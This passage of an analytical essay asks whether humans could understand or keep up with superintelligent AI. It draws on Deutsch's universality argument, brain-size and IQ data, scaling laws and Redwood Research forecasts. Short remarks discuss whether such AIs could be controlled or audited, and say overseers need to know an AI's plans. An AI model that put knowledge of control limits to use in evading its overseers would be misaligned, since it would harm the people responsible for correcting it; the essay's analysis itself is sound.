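6. So nothing that a superintelligence understands is closed to us in principle.

Deutsch told Patel that if an alien or an AI had a special organ for concepts that we lack, the organ would itself be a computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the mind. A device that sent the same signals would do the same job, and surgeons could connect one to a human brain. In his example, a person born without the part of the brain needed for love could feel love with a replacement.

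The argument depends mostly on its claim about software. Deutsch told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, although it would take some kind of nanosurgery to put it there. So on his account, a brain can have suitable hardware and still understand nothing. The difference between us and chimpanzees is a program, and nobody knows how it works. Turing proved that a universal computer can run every program, but it remains a conjecture that the one in our heads can explain everything.

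Deutsch defends his theory by arguing that believing in a barrier human understanding could never cross amounts to believing in the supernatural. Everything beyond such a barrier, he told the economist Tyler Cowen (2021), might as well be under the control of Zeus. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his theory, but he thinks that anyone who claims something is impossible to understand has to explain why, and that nobody has done so convincingly.

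However, something can have an explanation that one kind of mind can't understand. A chimpanzee can't understand why it rains, but rain still obeys the laws of physics. Similarly, a superintelligence might understand some laws of nature that humans never could, without those laws being supernatural. Deutsch's argument rules this out only if any mind that can explain rain can explain everything else too.

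The evidence from animals doesn't settle this. Deutsch told Cowen about the primatologist Richard Byrne's observations of gorillas, which learn a complicated series of hand movements for opening food. Gorillas with a disabled thumb kept making a movement that no longer did anything, which suggests they had never known what it was for. Patel gave Deutsch the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. That looks like a guess followed by a test, which is how Deutsch thinks science works. Deutsch replied that the cat was following an inherited program for getting through undergrowth and along branches. If he is wrong about the cat, creativity can exist in a limited form, and human creativity might be limited too.

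Cowen also asked why there should be a sharp break, since evolution is gradual. Deutsch guesses that our ancestors' capacity to store learned behaviour grew bit by bit. People can pass on simple behaviour by imitation, but to copy something complicated they have to work out its purpose, which takes the ability to explain. He thinks people then used this ability for tens or hundreds of thousands of years just to do what their elders did. This would fit the long delay before farming, although the climate also explains the delay.

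### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding's essay reaches a similar conclusion without using the theory of computation. It describes two "zero-to-one" differences between people and chimpanzees, symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, and argues that neither can be repeated. We already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make the predictions slightly better. It couldn't discover evolution by natural selection, because humans already have. It could harvest more energy than we do, but we already harvest energy in ways other than eating, which chimpanzees don't.

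This is a fair point about the planets but less convincing about science in general, because we can list only the subjects we already have. An astronomer in 1600 could have made a good list of the sciences and wouldn't have thought to include genetics or electronics. Whether a discovery counts as going from zero to one also depends on how we describe it. We could describe the first vaccine as one more medical treatment or as the first safe protection against smallpox.

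Vinding quotes two other writers who think we could understand much about a superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson responds to a claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they don't seem to understand anything abstract, whereas we have whole sciences about how minds work. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer made from the material of an entire solar system. He notes that we can already calculate how much computing it could do before its star died and how long its messages would take to reach another such brain.

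Humans can calculate the energy supply of a Matrioshka brain, and no chimpanzee can do anything like this with us, so the comparison with chimpanzees breaks down here. But Hanson and Naam are describing general knowledge. A person can know a lorry's maximum load without knowing what it is carrying. Similarly, calculating the brain's energy supply wouldn't tell anyone what it was planning, and people who have to approve or refuse an AI's plans need to know what those plans are.

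There may also be more thresholds. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on an internet forum, starts by noting that chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill them. So being cleverer isn't always enough for dominance, and humans seem to have crossed some more important divide. The discussion calls it an open question whether there is another divide between us and AI. One suggestion in the replies is that copying could be such a divide, because training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself, with everything it has learned, in seconds or minutes.

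AI systems can be copied, which complicates Vinding's argument. Vinding and the puzzle-box experiments both suggest that our great advantage over chimpanzees is our ability to pass on knowledge. If so, a machine that can pass on a whole trained mind goes further in the same direction. No human can do this, so it is a zero-to-one difference by Vinding's own test, though it would give AI systems a way to spread understanding rather than a new kind of understanding.

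### Rees's doubts

The cosmologist Martin Rees agrees that language and self-awareness were "a qualitative leap" from other animals to us, as he said in his Reith Lectures, which Gizmodo quotes, but he doesn't assume it was the last one. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) suggested that some aspects of reality may need a "post-human intellect", just as Euclid's geometry needs more than a monkey's intellect. He wrote in the New Statesman (2010) that attempts to understand our own brains would probably be among the first to reach such a limit. Another candidate is the nature of space and time, if the mathematics is too hard.

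In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, republished by Confluence, Rees answered Deutsch by name. He accepted that any process is computable in principle but argued that computing something is different from comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, a pattern that comes from a very short rule. The rule starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds a chosen number *c*. If *c* is 1, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on without end, so 1 is outside the set. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 is inside. Repeating this for every point on a plane (using complex numbers) produces a shape with endlessly intricate edges. A modest computer can draw it, but nobody given only the rule could picture it.

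The Mandelbrot set example is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have proved a good deal about the set and anyone can see it on a screen. People can't picture it unaided, but Deutsch never claimed they could. Rees gives a better example in *What are the limits of human understanding*, where he imagines a computer finding a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor. The computer would have searched through the calculated properties of millions of materials, and people could make and use the one it found without anyone understanding why it works.

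The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment separates computing from understanding more sharply. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for replying to Chinese messages. The person could produce excellent replies without knowing what they meant. Deutsch also distinguishes the two. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, we could still name it and study its properties, so it would limit our predictions more than our understanding. But the distinction also weakens his own argument. If understanding is something more than running the right program by hand, then being able to run a superintelligence's program by hand doesn't show that we could understand its ideas.

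Rees calls his view a hunch, and neither side can easily produce evidence. Nobody could give an example of a concept that no human can grasp. The closest thing to an example would be an AI that kept getting correct results by a method that experts couldn't follow after years of trying. So far, experts have been able to follow several of AI's most important recent proofs, which slightly supports Deutsch's view.

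### Differences between people

Patel's main objection was that humans don't seem equally universal. He asked whether the village idiot could have invented the theory of quantum computing if he had wanted to. He said that more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence.

Deutsch answered that such a large group can't all have defective hardware, and that they have different knowledge and interests. He gave the example of Brett Hall, a follower of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives learned languages they had never meant to speak, because they had to emigrate. The survey's lowest level did include many people who were still learning English, so Deutsch has a point about that figure. Hall goes further than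 Deutsch. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, he thinks that everyone has an equal capacity to learn, and that people differ only in their interest in the things society happens to value.

This is hard to believe. Patel pointed out that brain size is linked to IQ, and that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation he put at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads both sets of adoptive parents to treat them alike, perhaps between ages three and a half and four and a half. As Patel replied, this requires a trait that parents reliably respond to but researchers have never identified. A simpler explanation is that genes affect how easily people learn.

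Even so, the twin studies don't refute universality. They measure how people score on a test on one afternoon, while Deutsch's claim is about what a person could eventually understand with enough time and help. His claim is compatible with very large differences between people, such as one person taking ten years to learn what another learns in a week, because both can still learn it.

Harris imagined a more extreme case, in which a plague in 1850 killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and the survivors' descendants were no cleverer than the survivors. He thought that we would then have no internet and probably no concept of computation. Deutsch rejected the premise that IQ would stay fixed, but said that something like this scenario had really happened. For almost all of human existence, he said, people were capable of science but did none because they had the wrong culture.

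Deutsch may be right about that, but it makes his conclusion about AI less reassuring. He told Harris that AIs could differ from us only in speed, memory and quality of knowledge. If a Stone Age hunter and a modern physicist differ only in knowledge, then a difference in knowledge alone can be enormous.

### Finite speed and memory

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but real machines have limited memory, so they can't run programs that are too big for them. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, which is plainly false of real computers. Deutsch does make exceptions for memory and speed. He told Harris that a chicken certainly doesn't have enough memory to learn quantum computing. So he accepts that too little memory can put an idea completely out of a creature's reach, and thinks that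 humans escape this only because they can add more.

We can already store as much as we like on paper or disk, but we can't think about very much of it at once. Suppose solving a problem with 100 parts depends on noticing that two of them fit together. There are 4,950 pairs, so a person who checks one every ten seconds from written notes will finish in about 14 hours. If the solution depends on three parts together, there are 161,700 combinations, and checking them takes 19 days without sleep. With five parts, it takes about 24 years without sleep. Real problems usually have shortcuts, but people have to find those too. A mind that could take in all 100 parts at once might see the answer immediately.

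The gap in speed is far larger. A person working through a program of 10^15 steps by hand, at one step every ten seconds, would need more than 300 million years without a break. A single modern AI chip can do about 10^15 simple operations in a second. If the person made only one slip in a million steps, there would also be a billion mistakes to find. All eight billion people could finish in about two weeks if they could share the work equally, but in many programs each step depends on the result of the one before.

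Nobody would do this by hand. Deutsch would tell the person to use the computer and then try to understand the answer. This often works because the result of a long calculation has a short explanation. For example, an astronomer can explain an eclipse without tracking every atom in the Moon.

But sometimes there is no short version, and in mathematics this is provable. If, in any of the usual systems of axioms, the shortest proof of a provable statement were never more than a trillion times as long as the statement, a computer could find out whether any statement had a proof by trying everything up to that length. This would take absurdly long, but it would always finish. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every statement. So some provable statements have no proof shorter than a trillion times their length, and the same argument works for any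 other multiple. A superintelligence might find one of these proofs. We could check it with a computer and be sure that the statement was true, but we would have no hope of reading the proof ourselves. New concepts can make some of these proofs much shorter, but not necessarily short enough to read in a human lifetime.

Deutsch's argument makes it plausible that a human with unlimited time and equipment could understand any individual concept, whereas no amount of time and paper would enable a chimpanzee to do so. But the argument doesn't show how much a superintelligence could achieve while we were catching up. When Cowen said that he would never understand the distribution of the prime numbers, Deutsch replied that nobody can understand anything fully, and that his claim was only that we never have to stop. Even if we can keep learning forever, a superintelligence could stay far ahead of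 us, and its lead could keep growing.

### Whether people could keep up

Deutsch expects humans to stay close to AIs, because the technology that makes better AIs would also make better implants for human brains. Harris objected that AIs thinking a million times faster than people would do about 20,000 years of thinking every week. Deutsch replied that the AIs would complete one year of thinking before they completed 20,000, and would want to take us along with them at that stage.

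At that speed, however, an AI does a year of thinking in 32 seconds, which leaves people almost no time to intervene. Deutsch also argued that slower AIs would come first, and that people would have the same technology in their heads before the fastest ones arrived. At ten times our speed, an AI would need nearly six weeks to get a year ahead, and people might well keep up with the parts that mattered to them. A reply in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* is more pessimistic about quite modest speeds. Its writer imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, a speed difference of only about 30 times, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few of those days.

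Harris also asked what would happen if building a superintelligence turned out to be easier than connecting one to a brain, in which case we might need the superintelligence to tell us how to connect it. Deutsch found this implausible, but it is roughly the order in which things are happening. AI companies add computing power by plugging in more chips, while an implant requires surgery and years of trials, and nobody knows how the brain encodes an abstract idea. Existing implants let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they don't make anyone better at physics. Patel told Deutsch that he doubted whether anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. In the February 2026 interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch was still defending the view that artificial general intelligences would be no more dangerous than people.

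Even if the surgery worked, the neurons would still be slow. If a tenth of a person's thinking stayed in the original brain, even an infinitely fast implant could make their thinking only ten times faster, because that tenth would take as long as before. To think a million times faster, the person would have to move all but a millionth of their thinking into the machine. They might then understand everything a superintelligence did, but so might a chimpanzee with the same implant. Deutsch accepts that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody installed one. Unlike the chimpanzee, though, a person could decide to have the operation and know what it was for.

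## Evidence from brain size

David Deutsch accepts that a chimpanzee's brain could probably run a human mind, which would mean our extra brain tissue isn't what sets us apart. But human brains are more than three times as heavy as chimpanzee brains, and it would be strange if all that extra tissue, which takes a lot of energy to run, did nothing. If size does matter, we can ask how much ability extra brain tissue has added in the past, and what a larger mind might gain. Comparing species gives a very different answer from comparing people.

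### Elephants and whales

Larger brains are not always cleverer, since elephants and whales have much larger brains than ours. The masses and neuron counts given here are for the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles language and reasoning. A gram of brain takes up about a cubic centimetre, so each mass in grams is also the approximate volume in cubic centimetres.

| | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
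|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–10 billion (estimated) |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 or 12.8 billion (disputed) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | about 3 or 37 billion (disputed) |

The elephant data in the table come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The researchers suspect these neurons help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex was twice as heavy as ours but had only a third as many neurons. This fits the researchers' proposal that an animal's intelligence depends on its number of cortical neurons, regardless of brain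 weight.

Pilot whales may contradict that proposal. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined brain slices from ten pilot whales and estimated that they had an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human number. They concluded that the number of neurons doesn't explain why humans are cleverer than whales. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, reported that killer whales have more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

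Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think such counts are far too high. They ground half a minke whale's brain into an even liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. This gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain, a quarter of an earlier estimate based on brain slices. They predict about 3 billion for pilot whales. They attribute the high counts to tiny samples, as the earlier minke whale study had counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

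Mortensen and colleagues also counted only about 200 neurons per whale, so each one represented nearly 190 million. Small samples alone don't obviously explain a tenfold difference, though, because a random sample should be too low about as often as too high, and the team estimated its sampling error at about 8%. The new count also comes from a single animal, whose ancestors separated from those of pilot whales about 30 million years ago. The lower figures fit much better with results from the same method in other mammals, but nobody has yet used that method on a pilot whale.

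If the lower figures are right, humans have more cortical neurons than any other animal in the table, and whales fall between monkeys and apes. Even then, the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes a study in which people's cortical neurons ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and the lowest figure is close to a chimpanzee's. Some of that range may be measurement error, but a person with half as many cortical neurons as another person is not close to a chimpanzee in intelligence.

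### Brain size among primates

Size is a better guide among primates, whose brains are built more alike. In 2007, the psychologist Robert Deaner and three colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general mental ability of primate species, according to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* They had already found that some species consistently do better than others across many kinds of mental task. The size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex (most of the cortex) both predicted this ability well, but measures that corrected for body size did not.

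This surprised researchers, who had long assumed that a large body needs a large brain just to run it. The usual correction for body size is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for an animal of its size. Humans score highest, at seven or eight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than the more intelligent great apes, and the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel.

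Deaner thought that ignoring body size completely would also be a mistake, since it would make elephants and whales cleverer than us. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a milder correction for primates, in which brain mass must rise with body mass to the power of 0.27 for ability to stay the same, so an animal twice as heavy would need about 21% more brain. This correction fits the primate studies better than the encephalization quotient does, but it fails for elephants because it rates them about as clever as us. A five-tonne elephant weighs about 75 times as much as a person, so it would need a brain 3.2 times as heavy as ours to match us, and its brain is almost exactly that heavy.

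### Brain size and IQ among people

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also analysed the data in many other defensible ways, most of which gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 in a single large British sample of people aged 44 to 81.

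A correlation of 0.24 means that someone whose brain is one SD larger than average can be expected to score 0.24 SDs, or 3.6 IQ points, above average. This is a weak tendency. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

A larger brain does seem to be part of the cause of higher IQ. Lee and Morris (2025) point out that the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ, so the correlation isn't just due to differences between families. They also describe genetic evidence. If brain size affects intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, while a variant that raises IQ might do so without enlarging the brain. The 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume in one study all affected IQ in the same direction as brain volume. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 62% had a matching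 effect on brain volume, and chance alone would give about 50%.

Larger studies have since found a weaker pattern. Lee and Morris suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in important regions.

Comparing men and women also shows how badly the correlation can mislead when applied to differences between groups. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger on average. Given their correlation of 0.276, we would expect men to score about six IQ points higher, but men and women differ little or not at all in average intelligence. Other features of the brain apparently make up for the difference in size. Chimpanzee and human brains could easily differ in more of these features than men's and women's brains do.

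### What a brain ten times larger would gain

Redwood Research has used the correlation to estimate what a much larger brain would gain. It assumes that one SD of brain volume is about 12%, so each SD multiplies the volume by 1.12. The number of SDs in a tenfold increase is therefore

ln(10) / ln(1.12) ≈ 20.

Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, so each standard deviation (SD) of brain size adds about 0.3 SDs of IQ. At that rate, a tenfold increase in brain size, which is about 20 SDs, would add about 6 SDs of IQ, or 90 points.

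Redwood Research wanted to know how much an AI would gain from ten times as much training computation, which may be less than a brain would gain from being ten times larger. AI developers normally split extra computation between a larger model and more training data, so ten times the computation would make the model only about 3.2 times larger, and the gain falls to 3 SDs. The gain would also be about 3 SDs if the number of connections between neurons grows with the square of brain volume, because a brain ten times larger would then have a hundred times as many connections. Redwood gives 5 SDs for a case halfway between, although its own figures work out to about 4.

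The estimate of 6 SDs may be too high even for brains. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same, so brain size probably doesn't cause all of the correlation. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low for AI, because a larger AI can have more training data, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from. Redwood gives the calculation little weight and bases its forecast for AI mainly on how past models have improved.

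The calculation also assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of brain size adds the same amount of IQ. If each extra gram added the same amount instead, a tenfold increase would be 75 SDs of volume and add over 22 SDs of IQ. We can't use data from people to determine which assumption is right, because nearly everyone's brain is within three SDs of the average, from about 30% smaller to 40% larger, and the two assumptions give almost the same predictions over that range.

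### The same calculation for apes

We can compare the calculation with a real animal by applying it to chimpanzees, whereas no brain ten times larger than ours exists. Human brains are about 3.25 times as heavy as chimpanzee brains, a difference of a little over 10 SDs of volume. If each SD of volume corresponds to 0.3 SDs of IQ, the human–ape gap should be about 3.1 SDs, or 47 IQ points. With a ratio of 3.4, it would be 49 points.

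Better data on people change the result somewhat. In Cox and colleagues' sample, one SD of brain volume was 9.5% of the average. Combined with their correlation, this gives a gap of 54 points. But they calculated the correlation after adjusting for age and sex, and brain size varies less among people of the same age and sex. If one SD among them is 8% of the average, the gap is 63 points. If each gram adds the same amount of IQ, the gap is only 26 points.

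A typical chimpanzee would have an IQ of about 53 by the original calculation. People who score 53 need a lot of support, but they usually learn to talk and can follow spoken explanations of everyday things. No chimpanzee has learned to do this, even with years of teaching. So the real gap is clearly larger than 47 points, even between individual brains.

### If size explains only part of the gap

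The calculation may be roughly right about size, and most of the human–ape gap may come from how human brains are organized and from the language and culture that organization made possible.

The anatomical evidence for reorganization is mixed. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up a share of the cortex up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For the wiring underneath it, the figure was 1.7. But Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports a study that found the prefrontal region's share of cortical neurons had not grown in humans. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers and proportions of each cell type as the cortex of other great apes, but about twice as many neurons. In these respects, our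 cortex looks like a larger version of an ape's. Language might still depend on small changes in wiring that these measurements don't show.

If organization and culture do explain most of the gap, making an AI larger would add a lot of ability but would not come close to repeating the step from ape to human. Suppose an AI had the ability of an average person and its developers made it ten times larger. If it gained 6 SDs, it would be level with about the eight cleverest people alive. If it started level with those eight people, it would end up 12 SDs above average, far beyond anyone. But it would have had language and human culture from the start. To get another change as important as language, its developers would need a better design, which they might find but couldn't get just by buying more chips.

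### If the correlation can't be extended to apes

The other possibility is that size matters much more than the correlation among people suggests. This could be true if volume is only a rough measure of whatever affects intelligence. Suppose the number of neurons in a few important regions has a correlation of 0.6 with IQ, but only 0.4 with brain volume. If volume has no other connection with IQ, its correlation with IQ will be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which is what Pietschnig and colleagues found. Between apes and humans, those regions might have grown along with the whole brain. If they did, and if the number of neurons in them varies among people about as much as brain volume does, the effect of size between apes and humans would be two and a half times what the correlation with volume implies.

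In the extreme case, size explains the entire human–ape gap, and every further 3.25-fold increase adds another equal gap. An AI ten times larger than a human-level one would then be about two human–ape gaps above us.

But a large effect of brain size between apes and humans might not continue above humans, since growing from 449 to 1,460 grams may have taken the brain past a threshold for language. Growing by the same factor again, to about 4,700 grams, might then add only the roughly 3 SDs of intelligence predicted by the correlation with brain size among people. Apes and humans are only two data points, and they fit either a steady rise or a single jump. Elephant brains weigh nearly 4,700 grams, but they have only a third as many cortical neurons as ours, so we can't infer from them what a human brain of that size would do.

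## What more computing power has bought in AI systems

Apes and humans give us only two brain sizes from which to guess what a larger mind would gain. AI developers have much more data, because they have trained language models of many sizes and recorded how well each performed. The largest used millions of times as much computation as the smallest. But these records don't include apes, and models reached human level only recently, so using the records to estimate the gap between superintelligent AI and humans requires several more assumptions.

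### Scaling laws

In the first and usually longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers measure its errors by the loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss on that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

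In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls very regularly as training computation rises. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws, and theirs was roughly

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the computation, which is about a million times.

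Scores on benchmarks have often shown logarithmic returns instead. Among models from 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in computation added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. At this rate, if a model scoring 40% cost $1 million to train, a score of 52% would cost $10 million, 64% would cost $100 million and 76% would cost $1 billion. Plotted against the logarithm of computation, the scores lie near a straight line, but this line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, since most of the smallest models did no better than guessing and the line has to bend before it reaches 100%.

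### Ord's case for diminishing returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in January 2025 that such graphs are much less impressive than they look. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most of life we would expect more from 70 times the resources. Computer scientists usually give up on a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain, because brute force scales the same way. A program that cracks passwords by trying every combination of letters, for example, takes 26 times as long for each extra letter.

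At the time, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Ord pointed out that this reduces the computation every model needs by the same factor and doesn't change the slope of the line, so the next gain of the same size still takes ten times as much computation.

In October 2025 Ord made a gloomier argument about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that raising a score on a school mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took 10,000 times as much of this training. Letting the model think for 100 times as long had the same effect, but a company has to pay for that thinking every time somebody asks a question. Reinforcement learning had been cheap only because companies had started with so little of it. Ord thought they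 couldn't afford to scale it up much further, that growth in pretraining had already stalled, and that they might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence.

His arithmetic is correct, but whether returns diminish depends on what we count as a return. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. The last improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points to the accuracy of each step, but it more than doubles the success rate for the whole job.

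Ord accepted that the financial value of AI could grow quickly even while scores grew slowly, and so far it has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. By Ord's figures, training computation was growing only about fourfold a year. Revenue also rises when more people hear about a product, so it is a poor measure of ability. But each tenfold increase in computation doesn't seem to be worth less to customers than the one before.

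### Greenblatt's forecast in standard deviations

Neither loss nor revenue measures how far an AI would be above people. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to estimate this for the first year after AI takes over AI research completely. He guessed that the AIs doing the research would find improvements equivalent to six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about five years of progress at the usual rate. Each order of magnitude would triple the number of copies of the AI, make them 1.25 times as fast, and raise their ability by 1.2 standard deviations, measured among people in the same profession.

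Six orders of magnitude give roughly a thousand times as many copies, four times the speed and a 7.2 SD gain in ability. Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies, each thinking 50 times faster than a person and slightly less able than the best human researchers. A year later there would be 20 million copies. Each would think 200 times faster than a person and be about 6 SDs more able than the best human. Together they would do as much thinking as four billion researchers of that quality.

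Greenblatt's AI would still not meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. In a pool of two million people, that definition requires an AI to be 9.8 standard deviations above the best person, and Greenblatt's AI would be about two-thirds of the way there.

The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mainly from comparing AI models with people who took the same tests. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school admission test and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. The average gain over the five exams Greenblatt lists is 1.2 SDs. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which makes the gain about one SD per order of magnitude. He found a similar rate in programming contests and the same school mathematics competition, where OpenAI's models o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one SD better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used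 ten times as much computation as o1.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, improved faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the computation, or around 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt gives this result less weight because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs in practice took longer to pass through the human range. His calculation from brain size also gives higher figures, and he raised his estimate somewhat because of it.

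He also tried a method that doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a typical researcher at an AI company to that of the best few, a difference of perhaps 3 SDs. Five more years at that pace would add 7.5 SDs, almost the same as his main estimate. But both figures are only illustrations, and nobody can measure them until AI has made that progress.

#### Ranks or standard deviations

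Greenblatt says the error bars on his estimate are huge, and the choice of unit alone makes a large difference. He first expressed the same improvement in ranks, with each order of magnitude dividing an AI's rank in its profession by 20, so that an AI as good as the 2,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 100th-best. Once it ranks first, we have to imagine ranking it against the engineers of many other Earths. After six orders of magnitude, it would be about as good as the best person from a million Earths.

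In a profession of two million people, that is only a little over 2 standard deviations (SDs) above our best, because extreme ability is so rare under the bell curve. An AI 6 SDs above our best would match the best person from more than a billion trillion Earths. So two reasonable ways of describing the same progress give leads that differ by a factor of nearly three.

Greenblatt thinks that ranks probably fit better near the top of the human range and SDs fit better above it. He again uses Go as evidence, estimating that the best Go program we could make would have three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first programs to beat a champion, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. This argument is reasonable for Go, but extra ability may not bring the same gains in research. Greenblatt also warns that in some fields returns could drop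 off sharply just above the human range, even if no such drop is visible among people.

He expects that nobody could control the AIs he describes with anything like current methods. If they were only 4 standard deviations above the human range, and there were strict limits on their number and speed, people might just barely be able to control them with a great deal of auditing.

#### Six orders of magnitude in a year

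The assumption of six orders of magnitude is at least as uncertain as the SDs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 44, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, from six years of public progress. Greenblatt expects nearly four times as many orders of magnitude in one year.

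The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, since AI companies keep their best methods secret and Patel and Han tested only pretraining, and only on a small scale. Many methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times more efficient for a small model but four times more efficient for one trained with 100,000 times as much computation.

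Methods like this are also a problem for Greenblatt's forecast. Some of the past gains from better algorithms appeared only because companies kept buying more chips, and AI researchers who worked with a fixed number of chips for a year would miss out on such gains. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because he thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and their training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the results much.

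### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

A LessWrong post in August 2026 proposed a more generous conversion of about 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of effective compute, with a range of 25 to 100. Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs would be 18 points, although his SDs are for people within one profession.

This figure comes from comparing two S-shaped curves. Models' success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% with about one order of magnitude more effective compute. On IQ tests that use item response theory, people's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If both curves cover the same range of ability, one order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

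A more direct measurement gives a lower number. The TrackingAI project gives AI models IQ tests whose questions are meant not to be in their training data. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year, so this is close to Greenblatt's figure of 18 points per tenfold increase. According to the post, this rate is an underestimate because an AI finds some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, so its total score rises more slowly than its ability to answer any one kind of question.

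One reader objected that the curves have this shape because of how people choose tests, since nobody releases a benchmark that models already pass and designers make benchmarks hard enough to last. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but would be lopsided if plotted against compute itself, so the logarithm gives the simplest description.

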